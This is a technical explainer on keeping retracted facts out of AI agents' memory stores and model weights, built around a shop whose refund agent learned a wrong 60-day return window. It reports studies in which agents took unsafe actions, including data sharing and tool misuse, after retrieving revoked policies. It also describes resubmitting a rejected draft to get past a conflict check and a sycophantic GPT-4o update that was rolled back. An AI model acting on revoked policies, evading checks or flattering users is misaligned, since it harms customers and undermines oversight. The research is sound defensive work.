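- A pipe leads from each repair with a negative score to the drain.
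- The capacity of each of these pipes is the size of the score.
- A pipe too wide to cut leads from each repair to any repair that it needs.

The minimum cut is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal stops all flow from source to drain. The repairs to carry out are those still connected to the source after the cut. In the example, water can flow from the source through T1 and S1 to the drain. The minimum cut is the pipe from S1 to the drain, with a capacity of 0.5, and removing it leaves all three repairs connected to the source. If rebuilding S1 cost 12 instead of 5, its score would be −2.6, and the minimum cut would instead be the pipe from the source to T1, with a capacity of 2.4. S1 and T1 would stay withdrawn, and the shop would rebuild only B1.

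The solution is exact for the given values and costs, but someone still has to estimate them. In all six combinations of benchmark and event tested, the method restored more entries at a lower cost than a simpler one that favoured the repairs with the most value for their cost.

### How much MemoRepair could restore

The tests used ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call outside software services, and MemoryArena, in which they carry preferences and records through long series of tasks. The researchers deleted a source, corrected it, or changed a tool's interface, then examined the derived entries.

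Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-Mem, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use. At least 92% of the agents' recorded later actions used invalidated information. MemoRepair left none of the affected entries in use. This follows from its design, because it withdraws the whole cascade and had a complete record of dependencies. A policy of withdrawing the cascade and rebuilding nothing also left none in use. None of the six other systems has a function for withdrawing a cascade, so their results show how well ordinary updating and retrieval keep affected entries out of use.

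Far fewer entries returned to use. The table shows the share that did so after passing their tests. It excludes entries that the system had marked for removal from the start, so the shares would be lower if all derived entries were counted.

| Event | ToolBench: trying every repair | ToolBench: MemoRepair | MemoryArena: trying every repair | MemoryArena: MemoRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source deleted | 24.6% | 22.4% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
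| Source corrected | 48.8% | 45.1% | 35.6% | 33.1% |
| Tool interface changed | 38.7% | 36.5% | 18.4% | 17.0% |

MemoRepair restored over 90% of the entries that could be restored, using 57% to 76% of the resources needed to try every repair. But after a deletion, trying every repair restored less than a quarter of the entries on one benchmark and about one in eighteen on the other. On MemoryArena, most records and final answers needed the deleted source as an input, and nothing could take its place. A correction supplies a replacement, which is why the correction rows are better. If the supplier's page had disappeared instead of being updated with a new figure, the shop's B1 and S1 would probably have stayed withdrawn.

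MemoRepair also does better than removing everything on the paper's task score. The researchers calculate that score from how many of the entries each task used were missing or outdated, so it doesn't show whether agents completed more tasks.

The system's two safeguards depend on complete dependency records and broad tests before republication. When the researchers removed 1% of the dependency edges, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. Both figures fit the formula for a broken chain, 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ, if a typical entry lies about 19 edges from the source. A long cascade therefore needs much more complete records than the shop's, where R1 is only two edges away. When the system checked only the format of rebuilt entries, 88.6% of bad rebuilds passed, compared with 29.8% when it only ran test tasks. None passed the full set of checks, though a rebuilt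 entry can still be wrong in a situation that no check covers.

### Holding an entry back until it passes checks

The shop would have less to repair if its agent didn't treat each new entry as true from the moment it wrote it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a practice from databases, where a program first prepares a change and then commits it. Their software sits between the agents and a shared memory store. An agent stages a new entry as a draft, which other agents normally can't see, and the draft becomes a belief only after four checks:

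- **Evidence:** the agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, unless the source has very high authority, as users and trusted tools do.
- **Validity:** the present moment falls within the entry's valid time.
- **Conflict:** no better entry already gives a different value for the same attribute.
- **Dependencies:** nothing that the draft came from, at any distance, is awaiting withdrawal.

MemTX's conflict check considers timing before authority. Suppose one agent starts a task on the morning of 10 May, having seen a value of 60 days. Another agent then commits 30 days, and the first tries to save 60. MemTX rejects the first agent's draft because it is late, however authoritative its source. If neither value is late, MemTX keeps the one from the more authoritative source. If different sources are equally authoritative, it asks the user to decide.

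These checks would not have stopped F1 either, because the supplier's page supported it. MemTX therefore needs a repair procedure too, and what it does depends on the type of record:

| Type of record | After its source is retracted | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The system revokes it permanently | B1, R1 |
| Summary, user profile, search index entry or shared copy | The system quarantines it until someone rebuilds it from surviving sources | S1 |
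| Action that the agent can reverse | The system records that the agent must compensate for it | A return label that the shop can still cancel |
| Action that the agent can't reverse | The system logs it as a leaked effect | A refund already paid |

The agent can't restore a revoked belief, so it has to stage the new answer about order 17 as a fresh draft, which goes through the same four checks.

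Li and colleagues tested this on 90 short scenarios they wrote themselves, 60 with a trap and 30 in which the agent should just do the task. They also used a harder set of 56 scenarios, each combining several faults. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives: five published designs, which they reimplemented, and three of those designs with one MemTX feature added. They also replayed the accepted beliefs in 24 refund cases and counted irreversible actions based on a wrong value.

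| Model | Main set solved: MemTX, best alternative | Harder set solved: MemTX, best alternative | Harmful refund cases: MemTX, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96%, 82% | 88%, 68% | 0%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81%, 68% | 52%, 45% | 0%, 12.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94%, 83% | 89%, 73% | 0%, 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92%, 81% | 91%, 68% | 0%, 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76%, 78% | 93%, 77% | 0%, 25% |

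The strongest model, GPT-5.5, did about as well on the main set with the best alternative as with MemTX, but the alternative still led to harmful refunds, so a better model evidently doesn't make the checks redundant. However, the researchers built the scenarios around the kinds of fault that MemTX addresses, so the results show that its parts work as intended but give little evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

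Removing the cascade from MemTX lowered its score on the main set by about 11 percentage points. Treating all record types alike made almost no difference to the scores. The separate types add the log of actions to compensate for or report, which the tests of task success didn't score. The agent still has to do the rebuilding. In a scripted run of the harder set without a language model, MemTX correctly withdrew everything in the two longest chains that it failed, but nothing rebuilt the final belief within the allotted budget.

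### Where the checks lose track of an entry

MemTX can repair only recorded derivations. In one group of the harder scenarios, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX blocks such a summary when the agent declares the private source, but the agents did not declare it, so the software had no link to inspect. Every model failed every scenario in this group with all nine methods.

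An agent can also get past the conflict check by resubmitting the late 60-day draft in a new transaction after MemTX rejects it. The new transaction starts with the 30-day value already visible, so the draft no longer counts as late, and the system compares only the authority of the sources. With three of the five models, retrying this way defeated every method's protection against outdated values. To prevent this, the software would have to record that it had rejected the value, and why.

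Li and colleagues also mechanically checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the protocol, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. They found no state in which an accepted belief depended on a revoked one. An earlier check had found that a cascade didn't run after an agent abandoned a transaction, and they fixed this fault. The proof covers only recorded links, so it doesn't rule out either of the failures above.

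### Actions that cannot be undone

The shop can find refunds that the agent has already paid because of R1 if the store includes actions in the cascade and records an edge from each action to the entries it relied on. Recomputing the three refund judgements also helps find them, since any refund for goods returned between day 31 and day 60 now shows up as a mistake.

Pending actions are the first thing to stop. A refund waiting in a queue belongs in step 1 with the withdrawn entries, because otherwise it will go out during the repair. Compensation for a completed action is a new action that makes up for the old one, and it seldom restores the earlier state. The shop can send a customer a second email with the correct terms, but the customer may already have relied on the first.

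MemTX's log doesn't carry out any of this. An entry marked "compensated" records a decision that the agent should reverse something, but the software doesn't check the outside system to confirm that the agent did so. It also permanently classes each tool as reversible or irreversible. A refund may be easy to cancel for an hour but impossible to cancel after the bank has settled it, so the shop should check the state of each payment when it needs to reverse one.

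Prevention is more dependable, and MemTX has a gate for it. Before an irreversible action, the gate checks for unsettled drafts that the agents have written since the task began, and blocks the action until the agent commits or abandons any it finds. A stricter setting also requires the store to contain at least one belief that has passed the full procedure. But that belief needn't be related to the action, so a verified postal address could satisfy the condition for a refund. The main tests with language models didn't use this setting. It would be better to require that every entry behind the refund has passed, which again depends on the agent declaring those entries.

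The gate also cannot stop an agent that acts before committing anything for it to inspect. In four of MemTX's six failures in the scripted run, a corrupted tool result led straight to an irreversible action before any commit. A person's approval therefore remains useful for large payments, even when the memory store is well run.

### Noticing a change and getting the new value right

Withdrawing a derived entry requires noticing that something has changed, and rebuilding it requires working out the new value. A test that scores only the final answer doesn't show which step failed. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Its benchmark consists of simulated years in a person's life, with emails, calendar entries, contacts and tasks. A memory derives 48 items from these records. Forty-two are facts that a reader can find in the records, such as a friend's employer.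 The other six follow the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone who attended at least five one-off meetings in the past 90 days.

After a change, the share of affected items that the assistant answers correctly is

Update = (1 − m)r + ma.

Here m is the share of changed items that the memory fails to detect, r is the share of detected items that it re-derives correctly, and a is the share of undetected items that are right anyway. If m is 10%, r is 20% and a is 7%, the memory answers 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 18.7% of changed items correctly. Perfect detection would raise that only to 20%. With m and a unchanged, raising r to 90% would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 81.7%.

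The gain from detecting every change rather than none is r − a, so there is no gain if the new values are no better than the old ones. This happened with Qwen3.5-9B when the person changed a definition. A memory that detected no changes was correct on 7.5% of the affected definition items, and one that detected nearly all of them and had the model derive the values again was correct on 6.7%.

Each of the four open-weight models in the study re-derived at most 25% of the changed definition items correctly, while code that recomputed them exactly got at least 91% right. The code applies the same rules that the researchers used to produce the correct answers, so its score is an upper limit that an organization couldn't expect its own system to reach. On ordinary facts, most of the models did nearly as well as the code.

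One way to narrow the gap is to have the model write a program once and use it to do the counting. The table shows the share of changed definition items that the assistant got right with Qwen3.5-9B.

| How the memory derives the new value | Records changed | Definition changed | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a selection of records | 16% | 7% | 12% |
| A program that the model wrote | 74% | 69% | 78% |
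| Exact recomputation | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The programs need records with labelled fields, such as a date and a list of participants. Most of the serious errors were wrong results rather than crashes. Sending the error messages back to the model made more programs run but didn't repair more items.

A stronger model also helps if it sees all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50% of the changed definition items right from a selection of records and 92% from every relevant record, close to the 97% for exact recomputation in the same test. Supplying every relevant record took up to about 44,000 tokens for a single item. More evidence alone is not enough for a weak model, as Qwen3.5-9B got only 7% right with every record.

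Deletion is different because the right answer is often that the value no longer exists. Noticing a deletion raised the share of correct answers across all affected items from 9% to 58%, even though Qwen3.5-9B re-derived the entries. For deletions, the programs did worse than the model on items outside the definitions, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed. A program should therefore check that an entry's source still exists before rebuilding the entry.

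MemShift also shows that dependency edges can miss changes. Xu and colleagues tried a version that watched only the groups of records that the model had cited when it wrote an item. It missed 17% of the changed items after records changed and 32% after a definition changed, usually because a new record had come within the definition's scope or an old one had dropped out of its time window. Edges link an entry to the sources it came from, so they can't include a meeting that hadn't taken place when the entry was written. An entry can also become false just because time passes. B1 would have become false after 1 June even if F1 had been right and neither of B1's sources had changed, so it needed an expiry date as well as edges.

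The simulated records are tidier than real ones, and the definitions are precise rules, whereas a real user's idea of an important contact may be too vague to express as a program. Xu and colleagues also count "I don't know" as an error when a correct value exists. That is reasonable for a memory benchmark, but a shop would much rather have its agent say it doesn't know about a refund than give a wrong answer.

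### When to remove an entry and when to rebuild it

The shop should withdraw an entry as soon as its support fails and then treat rebuilding as a separate decision. Rebuilding is possible only if enough valid support remains. After that, the choice depends on how reliable the rebuild is and on what it costs to do without the entry. Suppose a rebuilt entry is right with probability r, each use of a wrong one costs H, and each use without a stored entry costs L, for instance because someone has to look the answer up. Leaving aside the cost of the repair itself, rebuilding is worthwhile when

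(1 − r)H < L.

With the earlier costs of $40 for a wrong refund and 2 cents for a reliable lookup, r must exceed 99.95%. B1 may meet that standard, because code can compare two dates without error, but a language model's summary probably doesn't. The agent can still use S1 to answer general questions, where a mistake costs less, and read the fact entry before it makes a payment. If each case would otherwise take $4 of staff time, a rebuild that is right 90% of the time breaks even.

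The comparison assumes that the lookup is better than the rebuild. If the agent removes a list of important contacts and asks the same weak model to work it out for each question, it repeats the same errors with every question. A program or a stronger model would help with either the lookup or the rebuild. Without one, the agent should say that it doesn't know.

Learned rules are the hardest entries to rebuild. If the surviving cases support a narrower version, the agent can propose it as a new rule, and the shop can test it by replay before the agent relies on it. The surviving cases don't support a narrower version of R1, so it stays withdrawn.

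## Keeping retracted entries out of later answers and later writes

After the repairs of 10 May, F1 is still in the store, marked invalid. The 60-day figure can come back in two ways. The agent may retrieve F1 because nothing checks the mark, or it may write the same claim again as a new, unmarked entry.

### Revoked policies in five memory systems

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues measured how often agents act on revoked entries. They tested Graphiti, Mem0, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), LangMem (a library that extracts and updates memories) and cognee (which turns documents into a searchable graph). In each system they stored a revoked policy beside its replacement. In eight of the nine scenarios, the revoked policy permitted something the new one prohibited, such as sending personal data to outside vendors. In the ninth, the revoked entry was a stored instruction to grant someone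 access.

A user then asked an ordinary question. The system returned the closest entries, usually up to ten, and the agent chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test ran each of nine models, from six companies, ten times on every scenario. The models received the text of the entries but not the dates or revocation marks.

The researchers filled the stores in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked. In indirect insertion, they supplied plain text that contradicted the old policy and left the system to work out what had changed. Indirect insertion is closer to how an agent learns of a correction. Revocation failed in three ways.

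| Failure | Where it occurred | Can an application filter out the old policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't record the revocation | cognee, LangMem and Mem0 with plain text (recorded in 0 of 9 scenarios) | No, because there is no mark |
| The system records it but hides the mark from the application | Zep with plain text (recorded in 6 of 9) | No, because the application can't see the mark |
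| The mark is visible, but retrieval ignores it | Graphiti (recorded in 4 of 9 with plain text), and Mem0 with its default filter switched off | Yes, if it does so at every read |

With direct insertion, cognee and LangMem deleted the old policy. Mem0 kept it with an expiry date, and its default filter left it out of the results. The researchers also tested Mem0 with that filter off, which shows what the filter prevents, though Mem0 doesn't normally run that way.

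Graphiti and the unfiltered Mem0 retrieved the directly inserted revoked policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and always ranked it first. The query doesn't depend on which model reads the results, so this is closer to nine independent tests per system than 81. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute, so policies with milder wording might have ranked lower.

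The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials on these two configurations, or 43.1%. The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. The rate was 81% in the four scenarios with no safety rule in the system prompt and 12.9% in the five with an explicit prohibition, where most of the failures came from one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups of scenarios also involved different actions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

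### Filtering before the agent reads

The researchers then repeated the trials on these two configurations with different defences.

| Defence | When it acts | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | While the agent reads | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action | After the agent decides | 18.1% |
| Filter that excludes revoked entries | Before the agent reads | 0 of 1,620 |

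The output check had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies. The instruction didn't help every model. GLM-5.2 did no better with it, and Gemma 3 27B chose the unsafe action slightly more often.

The Mem0 results are the clearest evidence that retrieval causes the unsafe actions. On the same data, the agents took 341 unsafe actions with Mem0's default filter off and none in 810 trials with it on. Those trials repeated nine scenarios, so they don't rule out rare failures, but there is good reason to expect the filter to work, since the old policy never reaches the model.

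A filter should still allow questions about the past. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that leaves deprecated memories out of ordinary retrieval but returns them on explicit request. With such a system, someone on the shop's staff could ask in June what the agent had on file in April without bringing the 60 days back into ordinary answers.

### Whether a model can ignore withdrawn text

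The instruction had little effect, partly because the prompt didn't show which policy was out of date. Clear labels help, as Gracia's test of corrections to EU law showed, but a value can still influence a model after it has been plainly corrected.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine open-weight models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by an unfinished sentence about the meeting's day. In a control, the first sentence was about a dinner, so the model saw "Thursday" in both versions. In eight of the nine models, the odds of Thursday relative to Monday were about 2 to 10 times as high after the corrected statement as in the control. An effect of this size could change the answer when the two days are almost equally likely, but not when the model is confident. If the control odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour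 of Monday, they would still be at least 100 to 1 after the corrected statement.

A model of this kind computes an internal state for each piece of text as it reads, and later text can't change that state. In six of the nine models, the old value reached the answer through the text that followed it, including the correction. Ding concludes that appending a correction is less effective than removing the text.

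In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) found a similar effect in eight models that handled requests such as bookings. They hid a value's original mention from the model and measured how far the log-odds of that value fell relative to its rival. The average fall was 14.66 when the value was current and 6.31 when the user had replaced it, so the old mention still had about 43% of its former effect. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old value's original mention than on the new value's.

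Direct instructions have mixed results:

- In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers told models to correct false information in questions the models could otherwise answer. The models corrected 48% of it and followed it 31% of the time.
- Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put whole conversations, including the user's requests to forget certain facts, in the prompt. GPT-5.6-Luna forgot as asked in 27% of the scored questions and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 54%. But DeepSeek also refused many questions about facts it should have kept.
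- *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, a benchmark of about 2,000 dialogues, also found that models struggle to disregard interfering information, and that a better memory doesn't make them better at it.
- *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which models that graded answers moved towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them. It also cites work in which such models often ignored a wrong reference answer.
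- In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models applied explicit decision rules and weren't swayed by personal stories that the rules made inadmissible, with or without an instruction to ignore them.

The last result may not apply to F1, because "60 days" directly answers a question about the return window, while a personal story doesn't contain a competing value for the rule the model is applying.

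Keeping a retracted entry out of the prompt is therefore safer than labeling it there. A retrieval filter can't remove an entry that a running session has already loaded. If the agent loaded F1 at nine and the shop retracted it at ten, the 60-day figure stays in the conversation. The software should either rebuild the prompt without F1 and any earlier replies that repeat it, or start a new session.

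### A guard for stores without reliable marks

An application can't filter entries by their revocation marks if the store hides the marks or never makes them. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard between the agent and the store that checks every result in two stages. It first withholds any entry that the store has visibly marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining entries, starting with the newest, and withholds the older of any two that seem to conflict.

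Two entries x and y conflict if they are about the same subject and show a sign of opposition. For the first condition, the guard reduces each entry to its set of content words, W, and requires that

|W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|) ≥ 0.45.

Word overlap is the number of words two entries share divided by the size of the smaller entry's set of words. Two entries show signs of opposition if they contain a pair of antonyms, if they each contain numbers but share none, or if they have different counts of negative words. "This supplier takes returns within 60 days" and "This supplier takes returns within 30 days" share every word except the number, so the guard would withhold the older one.

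The rule can also withhold a true entry. "This supplier takes returns within 30 days" and "This supplier refunds returns within 5 days" could both be true, but the guard would treat them as a conflict because they share the words "supplier", "returns" and "days" and have different numbers. A cap stops these comparisons from withholding any more entries once 60% of the results have been withheld.

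With directly inserted marks, the guard let through no unsafe actions on the two exposed configurations and withheld no current entries. This adds little to the filter's result because the guard reads the same marks, so the plain-text tests are more informative. On the two Mem0 configurations, the agents took 5 and 24 unsafe actions out of 810 with the store's filter and none with the guard. On Zep, which allows no filter, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810. Zep had split policies across several records and revoked only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked records. On cognee and Graphiti, the agents took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than with no defence (53 against 44, and 83 against 81). Across all the plain-text tests, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records (about 17%).

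An early version did much worse because, when two conflicting entries had no dates, it used their order in the search results to decide which was older. That order reflects relevance, not age. On a store that returned no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries and reports the conflict if it can't determine which is older.

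The guard can't help if the supplier removes its page without giving a new figure, because no newer entry contradicts F1. F1 then needs a mark that the application can read. The guard can also pick the wrong entry if the agent stores the 60-day claim again in June, because the false entry will then be newer than the true one.

### When agents write back, share a store or use tools

In the main tests, the agent made one decision and stored nothing. In a further experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took the cases where an agent had chosen the unsafe action and stored that decision. Three more agents then used the same store in turn for related tasks. The table gives each of these agents' share of unsafe actions.

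| How the decision entered the store | Decisions stored as current entries | Without a filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers wrote it as an explicit record | 356 of 356 | 98.0%, 95.8%, 96.3% | 71.6%, 79.5%, 83.1% |
| Graphiti processed it as ordinary input | 22 of 358 | 81.8%, 85.5%, 82.9% | 7.5%, 7.8%, 12.8% |

The unfiltered rates are high partly because the experiment included only cases where the first agent had already gone wrong. The filtered rates are more worrying, since the same filter had reduced unsafe actions to zero when nobody wrote to the store. The filter removed the revoked policy but missed the decision based on it, because that decision was a current entry with no mark. Graphiti's ordinary processing discarded most of the decisions, but an application that logs every decision is closer to the first row. Such a log needs a dependency edge from each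 decision to the entries it was based on, so that retracting F1 also withdraws the decisions that relied on it.

A second agent is a poor check on the first if both read the same store. In another test, one agent carried out a task, a second reviewed it using its own question, and a third planned the next task. All three retrieved the revoked policy every time. The reviewer chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 cases (96%) where the first agent had chosen it. The share was still 82% when the first agent stored nothing, so the policy itself caused most of the agreement. Judging by the number of runs, one model appears to have played all three roles each time, which would also make agreement more likely. With the filter applied to every agent's reads, none of the three took an unsafe action in 810 runs.

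The researchers also gave agents imitation tools, including a command line and a way to send data out. Agents misused a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs without a defence and in 8 with either the filter or the guard. A rule that blocked dangerous commands didn't reduce the 62, because the revoked policy led agents to take actions that the rule didn't cover. After those 62 runs, the researchers asked a second agent an ordinary question. It repeated the dangerous action 42 times without a filter and 13 times with one.

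### Copies that survive a retraction

Even a perfect filter on F1 misses copies of its text. According to *Always-On Agents*, most systems that forget an entry change one representation of it and leave the copies derived from it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) adds that deleted database rows can remain in unused parts of the file, and that search indexes and backups can keep their own versions. Mem0 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory to its history table, which is useful for an audit provided that the agent can't search the table.

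Retracted entries can remain in caches, backups and exported copies. If the application saves finished answers for reuse, each saved answer should list the entries it came from, so that retracting F1 also removes "you have 60 days" from the cache. A backup from April contains F1 without a retraction mark, so after restoring it, the shop has to reapply every later retraction before the agent may read from it. Exported files and other agents' stores are harder to correct because the shop may not control them. It can send a retraction notice to each recipient if it has recorded who they are, but an agent that was offline in May may miss the notice and copy the 60 days back into the shared store in June.

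A paraphrase in the same store is harder to find than an exact copy, and some systems merge old and new values into one entry. In *StaleBench* (2026), a memory library running on GLM-4.6 merged a series of updates about one person's career into a single entry listing all his employers with their dates. Marking that entry as revoked would hide the current employer as well as the old ones, so the system has to rewrite the entry instead.

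The agent may also be able to infer the claim again from other entries. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 private facts. After researchers deleted the entry that disclosed a fact and everything derived from that entry, the assistants answered fewer questions about the fact, but 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the remaining entries. Deleting up to ten more entries for each fact left 48% to 86% recoverable, and having a language model choose what to delete left 39% to 76%. The shop's refund log could reintroduce F1 in the same way. If it shows that the agent approved a refund on day 45, a later summary may state that the refund window is at least 45 days. The log should therefore record that the approval was a mistake.

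A user's request to forget something may delete nothing from the memory store. Xie and colleagues tested 135 such requests on six memory systems, and no system fully passed more than two. The standard was strict: a system had to keep the fact hidden under five kinds of trick question and preserve unrelated facts. A simple retrieval system stored the request like any other message and deleted nothing. Copilot's agent also only downvotes the memory instead of deleting it. When a user asked to replace a fact, most systems gave the new value, but they kept the old value hidden under trick questions at most 30.5% of the time.

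Deleting more aggressively can remove true entries. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem was one of the better systems at forgetting, but it correctly answered only 20% of the questions about facts it should have kept. In *StaleBench*, LangMem lost every version of 13% of the facts, because the model that processed an update also deleted facts about other people or things.

### How the claim comes back from outside

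The agent may also read the 60-day figure again. A price-comparison site might still show the old terms in June, just as copies of retracted papers often lack the retraction notice. The new entry would have a real address, a recent fetch date and an exact quotation, so its provenance record would look better than F1's did. If the store keeps the newest value, it will replace the correct 30 days with 60.

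Coding agents often reread material. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), 19% of one agent's reads and 9% of another's repeated an earlier read, even when the researchers had deleted nothing from the agents' histories.

The source may also be the shop itself. Suppose the agent wrote a help page in April that promised 60 days, and then finds it in a web search. It would be citing its own mistake as outside evidence. The shop should correct the page and keep hashes and addresses of everything the agent publishes, so that the software can trace such a page back to F1.

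An error can return after an agent's own output is corrected if another source still contains it. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), two models wrote articles from earlier generated articles and a packet of outside material. The researchers removed false details from the earlier articles but left them in the packet, and the models kept producing articles with the complete error. In one set of tests, every new article contained the complete error, whether or not the researchers had cleaned the earlier ones.

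### A record that blocks re-entry

To stop the 60-day figure from returning, the system must check for it when writing as well as when reading. It can do this by keeping a suppression record that describes the withdrawn claim and the evidence that would justify accepting it again. The record for F1 might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | This supplier's return window = 60 days |
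| Reason | The supplier corrected its page on 10 May |
| Period covered | All dates up to 10 May |
| Known copies | Hash of the old page, the comparison site, the shop's April help page |
| Evidence that lifts the block | The supplier's own page or a signed contract that sets new terms after 10 May |
| Next review | 10 November |

Some existing systems come close to this. VerMem, the system in *Verifiable Memory* (2026), hides deleted entries from retrieval and keeps a record of each deletion with its reason. But it checks new entries for duplicates only against active entries, so the record of F1's deletion wouldn't stop the agent from adding F1 again. No published test of a full suppression record seems to exist, so its error rates are unknown.

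The software could compare each new entry with the record in three steps:

1. Check whether the page's hash or address matches a known copy. This catches exact copies cheaply.
2. Reduce the new text to a subject, an attribute and a value, with values in standard units. "Two months" and "60 days" then become close enough to compare.
3. If the first two steps don't settle the matter, ask a language model whether the new text implies the withdrawn claim.

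Embedding similarity can help find records to compare, but it can't determine whether they match. Yadav found that similarity doesn't distinguish corrections from repetitions, so a block based on it alone could reject the corrected value of 30 days as easily as a paraphrase of the retracted 60 days.

The third step will make mistakes too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes that a model check every new entry for logical consistency before the system stores it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested a related check, whether the conversation history supported each new memory. Across three versions with a Qwen model, the check accepted 77% to 85% of the 78 bad memories and rejected about 30 of the 313 good ones. Comparing a new entry with one specific withdrawn claim should be easier, but these error rates are a reason to hold a doubtful match for review rather than reject it.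 Even a perfect support check would accept the entry from the comparison site, because the site does give 60 days.

The suppression record should stay out of the agent's prompt, because a note that "60 days" is withdrawn shows the model the figure again. If a privacy request requires deleting a home address, a suppression record that contains the address is another copy of it. The system can instead store a code computed from the address with a secret key, but the code would match only the same address in a standard format and would miss a description of the house.

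A permanent block can also become wrong. If the supplier does extend its window to 60 days on 1 September, and the system still rejects every statement that the window is 60 days, the agent will keep refusing refunds that customers are entitled to. The fetch date doesn't show whether the information is new, because a page read in September may contain text from March. The agent should look for evidence that the supplier issued new terms after the retraction, starting with the supplier's own page.

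When it finds that evidence, the system should write a new entry whose valid time starts on 1 September. It shouldn't remove the mark from F1, because the 60-day figure was still wrong in April. Qin and Lu restore an older value in a different case, when the update that replaced it turns out to be a mistake. The suppression record can stay in force for claims about dates before 1 September, so an old copy of the page still can't reopen the refunds from April.

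## Retracting what has been trained into a model's weights

Suppose that on 1 May, nine days before the supplier corrected its page, the shop fine-tuned its agent's model on April's conversations and refund decisions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples gave the 60-day window, and others showed the agent approving refunds under R1. On 10 May the shop can withdraw F1, R1 and every copy in the memory store, but the model may still approve a return on day 45 because it can now do so without retrieving anything.

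### Why the earlier steps stop working

Training software shows the model an example, measures the error in its prediction, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. One step looks like this:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(example; old weights)

Here L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which it grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. Every example shifts many of the same weights, so the model has no separate record of F1 that the shop could mark, expire or filter out.

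Subtracting F1's step afterwards wouldn't work either. The software calculated every later step from weights that F1 had already shifted, so F1 influenced those steps too.

The shop can keep a record of the training run, including the examples, their sources, their order and the saved versions of the model. This record shows which documents went into each version, but not how a document affected the model's behaviour. For example, the shop can confirm that the run included the supplier's page, but not whether the model would still refuse the day-45 refund if the page had been left out.

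### Estimating which examples caused a behaviour

Training data attribution is an attempt to supply that missing link. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates how a model's answer would change if someone retrained the model without a particular example. For a training example z and an answer q, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q).

The score is high when training on z and training on q would change the weights in similar ways. H describes how the error curves around the current weights. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so practical methods approximate it.

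The results are not yet reliable enough to retract anything automatically. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call the task "a fundamental open problem". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), earlier evaluations on pretraining data also didn't check whether high-scoring examples had the property in question. An example about refunds might score highly for the 60-day error only because it also mentions the supplier.

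The shop should therefore treat a high score as a reason to test an example by retraining without it and comparing the two models. An auditor tests a suspected rule in much the same way, by replaying tasks without it.

### The options and their costs

| Option | Main cost | What the shop must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everything useful that the model has learned since | A saved version from before the first bad example |
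| Retrain without the data | A new training run | Every training example and its source |
| Retrain only part of the system (SISA) | Several models to run for each answer, and possibly lower accuracy | Where each example went in training |
| Approximate unlearning | A short training run, after which the knowledge may return | Examples of what to forget and what to keep |
| Edit a single fact | A small calculation, which may leave related conclusions unchanged | The wrong fact and its correct value |
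| Override the model with retrieved text | Extra text in each prompt, while the old knowledge stays in the weights | A current entry in the store, with its source |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Restoring one removes everything that later training added, so the shop only has to know that the harm began after the checkpoint, not which example caused it.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed changes OpenAI had wanted, including fresher data and better use of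 memory and user feedback.

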